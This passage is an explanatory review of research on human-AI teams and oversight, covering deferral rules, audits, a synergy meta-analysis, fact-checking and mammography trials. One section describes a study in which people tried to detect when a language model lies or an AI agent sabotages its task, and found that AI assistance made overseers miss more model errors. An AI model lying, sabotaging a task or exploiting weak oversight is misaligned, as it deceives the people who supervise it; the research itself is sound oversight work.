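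Other researchers do not assume that a person is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. The paper's system learns how a person's accuracy typically changes over a session, tracks their recent results, and gives the person fewer cases when they seem to be tiring.

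This raised the team's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points on images, in tests with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, but there were only 200 answers per annotator, so the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the learned pattern. Withholding the person's recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, as long as the person tired in the expected way. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use such records to monitor workers. They also warn that the system takes over more cases when it judges the person unreliable, even if the model itself is wrong.

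There may also be no practical way to find the best rule. Campagner and colleagues report that De Toni and colleagues studied how much computation it takes to achieve complementarity through deferral, and found it infeasible in general. Campagner and colleagues count conformal lists as a kind of deferral, so the result may not apply directly to a rule that only chooses who decides. In any case, a general result like this doesn't rule out a good approximate rule for a particular bank or hospital. It does mean that the bank has to test the rule it gets, because training alone doesn't guarantee the best one. (The next section reports how routing cases worked in a 2026 study of AI safety tasks.)

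### What deferral does to the overseer

Deferral leaves the analyst with harder cases. Suppose she is right on 98% of easy payments and 75% of hard ones, and four in five payments are easy. Her overall accuracy is about 93%. If the model decides the easy ones, her accuracy falls to 75%, although her skill hasn't changed. A bank that used her old average in the formula would set the threshold at about 87% instead of 69% and send her hard payments that the model should have decided. Hard payments probably take longer than six minutes, so the staffing plan would also be wrong.

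She also loses the easy cases that gave her practice and reminded her what an ordinary payment looks like. But some people may prefer the harder work. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people who received cases an AI had handed over felt more capable and more satisfied than people who received random ones.

Deferral rules can also send people a disproportionate share of cases from classes that were rare in training. Pesenti and his co-authors tested three standard rules on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When the rules handed over a tenth of all X-rays, they handed over between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. In two other tests, on galaxy pictures and tweets, at least two-thirds of the cases handed over belonged to a class that the researchers had made rare in training.

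To test how a lopsided mix affects people, the researchers asked 226 online participants to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants were right 75% of the time with an even mix, and about 65% of the time when nine in ten galaxies were of one kind, whichever kind it was. They were less accurate on the common kind than participants were with an even mix. For example, accuracy on smooth galaxies was 62% when most were smooth, compared with 72% with an even mix.

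Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more balanced mix and, after a long run of the same answer, switched when they shouldn't have. This explanation is tentative, and studies of airport screening have found the opposite problem, with people missing rare targets. The participants also got no feedback, whereas analysts often get some eventually. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption in CoDoC's calculation that people are equally accurate whichever cases they receive. The bank could at least tell its analysts what mix to expect.

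The workload also becomes less predictable. If the bank processes 1,000 payments an hour and the model hands over 3%, the four analysts are fully occupied with 30. On a holiday evening with 2,000 payments and unfamiliar spending patterns, the model might hand over 6%, or 120 an hour. The bank could let the queue grow, or hand over only the 30 least certain payments and let the model decide the other 90 when it is least reliable. Customers wait longer for a decision when the queue is longer, so the right threshold for handing over a payment changes with the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this problem of congested experts.

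The most serious gap is that confident errors never reach a person. If criminals learn to imitate ordinary purchases, the model may be 99% confident that their payments are honest and release them all. The number of cases it hands over wouldn't rise, so the analysts would see no sign of trouble in their queue.

### Random audits

The random checks suggested earlier for unflagged decisions can also find high-confidence errors among the payments that the model decided without passing them to a person. The analyst should again make her own decision before she sees the model's answer.

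If 1% of the kept decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is 0.99ⁿ. The bank therefore needs to check 299 payments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. An auditor who recognises only half of the errors she sees needs to check about twice as many.

| Actual error rate | Sample needed if the auditor recognises every error | Sample needed if she recognises half |
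|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If a check takes six minutes and an analyst spends 45 minutes of every hour on cases, one analyst needs about 40 hours to do 299 checks. If the four analysts set aside three of their combined 30 checks an hour for audits, they need about 100 hours. A sudden failure could do a lot of damage in that time, unless it pushed the error rate so far above 1% that the audits caught it early.

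Finding one error doesn't show that the error rate is as high as 1%. Even if the rate were only 0.1%, a sample of 299 would contain at least one error about a quarter of the time. To estimate a rate near 1% to within half a percentage point, the bank would need roughly 1,500 checks.

The auditor's own mistakes are a bigger problem. If she wrongly rejects 3% of correct decisions, she will report about nine false errors in 299 payments, compared with about three real ones. The bank therefore needs better evidence to settle every disagreement, such as a call to the customer or a later fraud report.

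A purely random sample can also miss errors concentrated in a small group. If one payment in 1,000 comes from a new kind of shop and the model gets all of these wrong, a sample of 299 payments will probably include none of them. The bank can check more payments from new or high-risk groups, as long as it gives each of those payments less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

Audits have uses besides finding errors. If the bank mixes the audited payments into the analyst's normal queue, she gets a more ordinary mix, with some easy cases again. The bank also learns how she decides the kinds of payment that the model normally handles. Without audits, it would have new records of her decisions only for payments that the model handed over, and couldn't tell whether the rule was still leaving the right ones to the model. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional extra case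 for a similar reason, because a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired person has recovered.

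## Experiments that compare people, AI and the two together

To find out whether a human-AI team beats both of its members, researchers have to measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many studies don't test the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. Those papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 results because many experiments tested several versions of a task or measured performance in several ways.

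### One scale for many tasks

Some of these experiments counted correctly sorted images, while others measured errors in price estimates or rated the quality of a text. To average such different results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages as a multiple of the spread in individual scores:

g = (team's average − comparison average) ÷ standard deviation × correction

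The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. Small samples tend to exaggerate the gap, so the correction shrinks g, by about 2% for two groups of 20 people.

Suppose people working alone get 70% of answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and people with an AI get 76.4%. Then g is 0.64, which researchers usually call a medium to large effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the AI does better than about 74% of people without it. But the same gain would give a g of 1.28 if the standard deviation were 5 points, so g alone doesn't show how much accuracy rose.

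The comparison average is the person's for augmentation and the better member's for synergy.

| | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where people did better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
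| Synergy where the AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with an AI than without one, but the team did worse than the better of the two working alone. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average loss would be a little over two points. The loss is small, but an organisation in the typical experiment would have got better results by using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better.

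The figure for augmentation is probably too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if the AI had helped people. They found no such signs for synergy. The test for synergy is slightly too strict, because it compares the team with the higher of two measured scores, and luck helps decide which score is higher.

### Birds and hotel reviews

The largest difference in the table is between tasks that people did better than the AI and tasks that the AI did better than people. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding whether to trust themselves or the AI.

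They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. Two of its results were:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

We can estimate how often people chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's if we assume that the two made errors independently and that people never abandoned a correct answer that the AI agreed with. With the birds, exactly one of the two would have been right on about 36% of the images, and people must have picked the right answer in 86% of those cases to reach 90% overall. With the reviews, exactly one would have been right on about 48%, and people picked correctly in only 60% of those cases. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been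 right in 69% of them.

This fits the explanation that Vaccaro and colleagues offer, but part of the pattern can be explained without psychology, because overriding a more accurate AI does more harm, as in the "dominance trap" in the clinical studies. The meta-analysis can't separate the two causes, because the tasks that people did better than the AI also differed from the others in many other ways.

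### Decisions and creations

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of answers, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the meta-analysis, gives as examples classifying deepfakes and diagnosing patients for decision tasks, and summarising social media posts and generating images for creation tasks. It says that on many creative tasks human-AI teams were "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently".

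The evidence is too weak to conclude that human-AI teams do better on creation tasks than either the person or the AI alone. Only 34 of the 370 results came from these tasks, and their average of +0.19 was not significantly different from zero. The difference between creation and decision tasks was significant, so there is stronger evidence that teams did relatively better on creation tasks than on decision tasks.

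Vaccaro and colleagues think the reason is that creation tasks are easier to divide between a person and an AI. A person can supply the idea for an image while the AI fills in the details. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their four results averaged +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

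The results on decisions matter more for oversight, because an analyst who approves or rejects a block is choosing from a fixed set of options, as is a programmer who accepts or refuses a command.

### What the average leaves out

The 370 results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that 97.7% of the variation in synergy came from something other than sampling error, mostly real differences between tasks, systems and people. The average of −0.23 therefore covers teams that did much better than their members as well as teams that did much worse. That average is a reason for our bank to test its own team, but a poor prediction of how that team will perform.

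The systems are also old, since the search for studies ended in June 2023. Many participants were online workers or students, and the tasks researchers chose for them may not resemble the settings where organisations use AI. Tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone were left out, because the comparison required a score for each working alone.

Most experiments measured overall accuracy or a similar metric. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can still make sense to keep a person who lowers average accuracy but prevents a few very serious errors.

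### Did participants get a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They found that the typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

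Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without this feedback.

| | Number of results | Average synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations were associated with synergy only when people also got feedback. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanation. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, but people who have seen the outcomes may learn which explanations to distrust.

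The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and it rests on only 24 results. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave some participants feedback and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or better systems. Berger and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they controlled for other features of the studies one at a time, but they describe their results as correlational. In the census experiment described earlier, workers learned the outcome of every case and still didn't become more accurate when they saw the AI's confidence.

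Many overseers get little feedback at work. If a fraud analyst approves blocking a payment and the customer never complains, she may not find out whether the payment was legitimate. An experiment without feedback underestimates what people could learn to do, but it may show fairly accurately how they perform in such a job.

### Did participants know enough to choose well?

Researchers often conclude from these experiments that people trust an AI too much or too little. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that this conclusion is fair only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from the information provided. The best choice can still turn out to be wrong. For example, taking an umbrella is sensible when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, even if the day stays dry.

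One example is an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be late. The participants know that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a prediction of "late" is right 80% of the time. If only one in ten is late, the prediction is right 31% of the time, because false warnings outnumber true ones. Ignoring the warning could therefore be a mistake or a sensible choice, depending on how often flights are late. Participants also see a confidence score, but the instructions don't explain precisely what it measures.

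Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from an earlier survey. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. In 14 of the 39, participants also got a flat fee however well they did, so they had to guess whether speed, caution or accuracy mattered most.

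This is a strong objection to calling the participants biased, but it doesn't overturn the finding on synergy. The 46 studies are a different sample that only partly overlaps with that of Vaccaro and colleagues. If a team scores 69% and its AI scores 73%, the team did worse than the AI, whatever the reason. The objection does change the remedy, because the bank might gain more by telling its analyst how often flagged payments are legitimate than by training her to overcome a bias.

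### Fact-checking with and without an AI

Newer experiments use language models and tasks closer to real oversight. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online participants to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each of the same sentences up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those ratings that agreed.

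The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual participants on 75.1%, and a majority vote among the participants on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues then had people decide the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote 71.3%. The combined accuracy was 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone. The researchers chose a threshold that worked especially well on these same sentences, so the result looks a little better than it would on new ones, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI.

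They also tested whether an AI could help people with the doubtful sentences. One group worked without the AI, and each of the nine other groups saw a different selection of its output.

- *Search results and quoted evidence.* When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64.0% and 61.5%).
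- *The AI's verdict and reasoning as well.* When the AI was right, people's accuracy rose to 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so overall they gained nothing significant.
- *Two opposing cases.* People saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This neither helped nor hurt significantly.

Showing people evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy on these sentences. With a majority vote among people who saw this evidence, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

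The evidence may not account for all of the last two points. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, and some of the people who later saw the evidence had practice from taking part before. In a later round, individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. By then, showing evidence made no significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered people's accuracy. Help that suits beginners can therefore make experienced people less accurate, and the results of a single test of a new interface may soon be out of date.

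### Eight tasks from AI safety

Shi and colleagues, in a project led by Jain, tried to extend this success to a wider range of work. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of which were relevant to supervising AI. In some, people had to recognise when a language model was lying or an AI agent was sabotaging its task. In others, they had to judge whether a robot's plan was unsafe or answer questions about different cultures. The researchers excluded tasks that a screening model got right 70% of the time or more, so the results don't cover work at which AI rarely fails.

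Working without help, groups of three people got 62.5% of the items right by majority vote (strictly, by choosing the most common answer). Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. The combinations were as follows:

| | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

A perfect chooser would therefore have been right on 78.0%, almost 13 percentage points more than Sonnet alone. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet and Gemini would have given lower accuracy than choosing perfectly between a model and people. The two models' errors were also more strongly correlated (0.60) than those of people and a model (0.41).

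Only one party was right on 28% of items, and on 55% of those it was Sonnet. A rule for choosing between the two therefore has to pick correctly on more than 55% of those items to beat Sonnet. Shi and colleagues evaluated 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and human-model pairing. For each combination they reported the selection rule that did best on the test items, which favours the rules. Even so, the rules scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, with gains in some combinations and losses in others.

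This is probably because the confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, while agreement among the three people had only 0.64. The problem was easier in the fact-checking study, which covered one kind of task, based its confidence score on up to 50 ratings of each sentence, and found that people were clearly better than the AI when that score was low.

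Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table shows how accurate the groups of three were without and with this help.

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
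|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the same model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the same model got right | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |

Both kinds of help changed the first row little, but they made people much less likely to be right where the model was wrong, which is where an overseer is needed. On detailed unsafe plans, for example, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions. People's errors also overlapped more with the model's, so combining their answers would have helped less, even with a perfect way of choosing between them.

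Offering people alternative answers didn't protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. On the lie-detection items where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. The smaller questions sometimes left people little to do, since Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers on the questions about cultures.

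These comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the changes, because the researchers collected each condition in a separate study and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Small differences in data handling also affected the results. On the cultural questions, the researchers' software at first discarded about a quarter of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers from people who got the smaller questions. Until the team corrected this error, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the smaller questions on that dataset.

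Still, accuracy on the cases the models got wrong fell by about 15 points with two methods and two models. Differences between the groups of people probably don't explain all of that, especially since Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect when they showed people the AI's verdict and reasoning.

### Ordering stock

Some recent human-AI teams have done better than either the person or the AI alone. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, ran a classroom game with 69 participants. In each round, the player ordered stock of one product, earned a profit on sales and paid to store unsold stock. A standard algorithm recommended an order, and in some versions a language model reviewed that recommendation and suggested its own order. The researchers scored each game by profit.

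| Who decided | What they had to go on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Past demand and costs | 0.376 |
| Person | Algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model | Algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model | The same, plus a person's advice every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person | Recommendations from the algorithm and the language model | 0.534 |

People who saw recommendations from both the algorithm and the language model did about 10% better than the better of two baselines, which were people who saw only the algorithm's recommendation and the language model working without a person. The experiment therefore measures how much the language model added to an existing tool, not how much AI as a whole added to an unaided person.

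In the experiment in the fourth row, the team did slightly worse than the model alone when the model placed the orders and people could only give occasional advice. The team did much better when people approved or changed every order. This favours a person in the loop over one who only steers, at least when there are few decisions and enough time for each. Baek and colleagues caution that a better way of giving advice might narrow the gap.

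People helped most visibly when they noticed something the model had missed. In one game, some deliveries never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit, so it ordered too little. The language model didn't always detect the problem, but many players raised the order. Players also adjusted to sudden changes in demand and to the season for selling blazers.

An average gain could arise without anyone benefiting from teamwork if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing the distribution of scores. If 80% of people would score below some level whether they played alone or copied the AI, but only 40% of those working with it do, at least 40% must have scored higher than either could alone. They estimated this minimum at between 30% and 60% in the three games. But the calculation can't produce a negative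 result, and with only about 20 people per game and version, chance alone can push it above zero. The average gain for an individual was clearly positive in only one of the three games.

### Checking court cases

A court can issue a default judgment against someone who never responds to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, the court's lawyers have about four minutes to check each request for such a judgment from companies that buy unpaid debts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks these requests against seven legal requirements and quotes the passages behind each recommendation. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it.

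Averaged over the seven requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students alone, and they were 25.9% faster. The experiment had no separate AI-alone group, but the researchers could score the assistant's own recommendations on the same cases. On average, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant 93% and students with the assistant 94%.

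The team was one to three points ahead of the assistant on six requirements and two points behind on the seventh. Worledge and colleagues don't claim that this lead is statistically significant, so the study is good evidence of augmentation but only weak evidence of synergy. Its result still differs from the pattern in the meta-analysis, where teams usually did much worse than a more accurate AI.

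Most cases met most requirements, so average accuracy doesn't fully show how well students caught violations, which matters to the people being sued. For example, the company mustn't ask for more money in its request than in its original complaint. With help, students' accuracy on this requirement rose only from 90% to 91%, but the share of the 18 violations they caught rose from 61% to 94%. Students caught only half of the six violations involving gaps in the record of who had owned the debt, with or without help.

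In both the court study and the inventory game, people could check the AI against evidence. The students could compare each recommendation with a quoted passage, and the players could see that a delivery hadn't come. The evidence that helped fact-checkers worked in much the same way. By contrast, someone judging a hotel review has little except the text that the AI has also read. Jain and colleagues varied the evidence within one task and found that quoted passages raised accuracy significantly, while search results alone didn't. Access to evidence could plausibly explain why teams succeed at some tasks and fail at others, but none of these experiments tested that explanation. The court study also shows that an AI's verdict need not do harm if people can check it quickly, although students still accepted some wrong recommendations.

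### Chess

Chess has a much longer record, though from tournaments and not controlled experiments. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of players and machines. Two American amateurs using three computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the amateurs won because they were so good at directing their machines. For years, people cited this result as proof that a person and a machine together would beat the best machine.

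The best chess programs have improved since then and are now far stronger than any human player, and the human contribution has become much harder to detect. These programs are probably well past the break-even point at which a person's overrides start to do more harm than good. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, the great majority of top-level games now end in draws. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so there is also little room for anyone to show an advantage.

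Correspondence players still decide which lines of play their programs examine, so people may still add something despite the draws. But the team's lead in 2005 depended on how good the programs were at the time, as did the 2016 lymph-node result. Chess may also be an unusually hard game for a human partner to improve on the program's choices, because the board shows nearly everything a program needs to choose a move. A fraud model has less complete information about a payment, and an analyst can learn more by phoning the customer.

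## Evidence from medicine

Most of the experiments so far used test cases, where a wrong answer harmed nobody. Breast screening provides evidence from real patients, because researchers can follow the women afterwards and count the cancers that screening missed. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). An AI system can therefore replace one reading and still leave a person in the loop.

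### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain what the radiologists did with it:

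- *Number of readers.* One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9. Two read each scan that scored 10, about 7% of the total.
- *Marks.* For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but had instructions to switch on the marks only after reading the scan themselves.
- *Decision.* The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could take difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together.

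The AI made none of the final decisions. In the 342 cases where the software failed to analyse a scan, the woman got standard screening instead.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reporting how many cancers had surfaced after screening. The table combines these results with the earlier counts.

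| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. (The 44% refers to readings, not hours, and the trial might have saved less time if the remaining readings took longer.)

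### What the interval cancers show

*Interval cancers* are cancers that a screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the trial's main outcome because finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily good for patients. Some small cancers would never have caused harm, so finding them leads to needless treatment.

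The trial tested for *non-inferiority*, meaning it set out to show that screening with AI wasn't worse than standard screening by more than a chosen margin of 20%. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is below 1.20, so the AI group narrowly passed. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the interval also includes a rise of up to 18%. The headline of Lund University's press release on the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, includes the phrase "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

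Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found. With AI, it was 80.5% (338 of 420 cancers). The improvement was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Even at the favourable end of the 95% range, it would have fallen by about 33. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Finding them early might save lives, or it might lead to unnecessary treatment. The types of cancer are fairly encouraging, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and the least aggressive kind of non-invasive cancer did not increase, but the published results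 don't include deaths.

### What MASAI leaves open

MASAI had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so it can't show synergy. It also had no group in which one radiologist read alone, so it doesn't measure how much the AI added to a single radiologist's work. But the group with AI, in which a single radiologist read most of the scans, did better than the group in which two radiologists read scans without it. Screening programmes pay for a second reader because one reader alone misses more cancers, so this result is strong evidence for augmentation.

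The trial tested the marks, the risk scores and the second reading of high-risk scans together, so we don't know which of them produced the benefit. Hernström and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the scores early, hoping the radiologists would recall fewer healthy women from the low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk ones. This approach uses the same deference that led radiologists into errors in the experiments with misleading mammogram suggestions.

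The radiologists do not seem to have simply obeyed the system. It labelled 655 scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39%. It is harder to tell whether low scores made them less careful. With AI, they found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, compared with 40 without it, but the difference could be due to chance.

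The benefit may also have grown during the trial. Sánchez reports that the increase in cancers found was about 20% among the first 80,033 women, which was not quite statistically significant. By the end it was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI, helped by the test results of women they had recalled. This would fit the finding that feedback is associated with synergy, but the rise could also be due to chance.

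The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists recall few women. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. Their results may differ from the trial's if they use another system or let a radiologist see the marks first.

### Screening studies with other comparisons

The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other prospective studies that come closer to the comparisons MASAI lacks. In the AI-STREAM study in South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each scan, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. The recall rate didn't change significantly. This comparison directly measures augmentation, although the study wasn't a randomised trial.

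The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study did include AI alone. Radiologists and AI read the same women's scans, so the researchers could compare several arrangements. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (range 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The pair therefore seems to have found slightly more cancers than AI alone, which would be a small synergy in detection. But the AI worked alone only for the first reading. Scans it flagged still went to radiologists, who decided together whether to recall the woman.

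The review also calculates an average increase of 13% across MASAI and these two studies, but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

### PRAIM: AI in routine German screening

In the German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied AI in ordinary practice. They analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the scans. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose whether to use software with AI. A scan counted as part of the AI group if at least one of the two used it.

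The software helped by tagging more than half of all scans as "normal", meaning highly unsuspicious. It also had a safety net. After a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious, an alert appeared if the software had rated the scan highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 in the other group (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

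The correction matters a great deal, because without it the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000 and the AI group had more recalls, not fewer. Some radiologists had used the AI software for scans tagged normal and switched to their old software for the others, partly because the old software had better tools for examining suspicious scans. This left the comparison group with more cancers to find. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to estimate how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the AI software for a scan with a given tag, and they gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group.

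A test with a pretend treatment produced a difference close to zero (0.8%), as it should if the correction works. But the range was −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test couldn't rule out a remaining bias of several points. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara, the company that makes the software. PRAIM supports MASAI but couldn't replace a randomised trial.

### Who corrected whom

PRAIM is most useful here for its data on how often the AI and the radiologists corrected each other. The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts displayed. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right.

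Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. For each cancer they found this way, they recalled about 94 women without cancer. That may still be worthwhile, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall, and only 82 of the 1,905 women had a biopsy.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Radiologists would have read 57% fewer scans and recalled 15% fewer women than with standard screening. They would still have found 16.7% more cancers than with standard screening, compared with 17.6% more when they read everything. A screening programme must therefore decide whether a few extra cancers found are worth the extra recalls and reading time. The calculation can't show whether the AI could safely work alone on these scans, because cancers that both the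 AI and the radiologists missed had not yet been found.

PRAIM also raises a stronger concern about needless treatment than MASAI. More than half of the extra cancers were non-invasive, and the increase in invasive cancers wasn't statistically significant. The study had no results on interval cancers when it was published.

### When radiologists gained nothing

AI doesn't always help radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. They varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's predicted probabilities and whether the radiologist saw the patient's history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray.

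The researchers compared each assessment with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's judgement would have reached 0.88.

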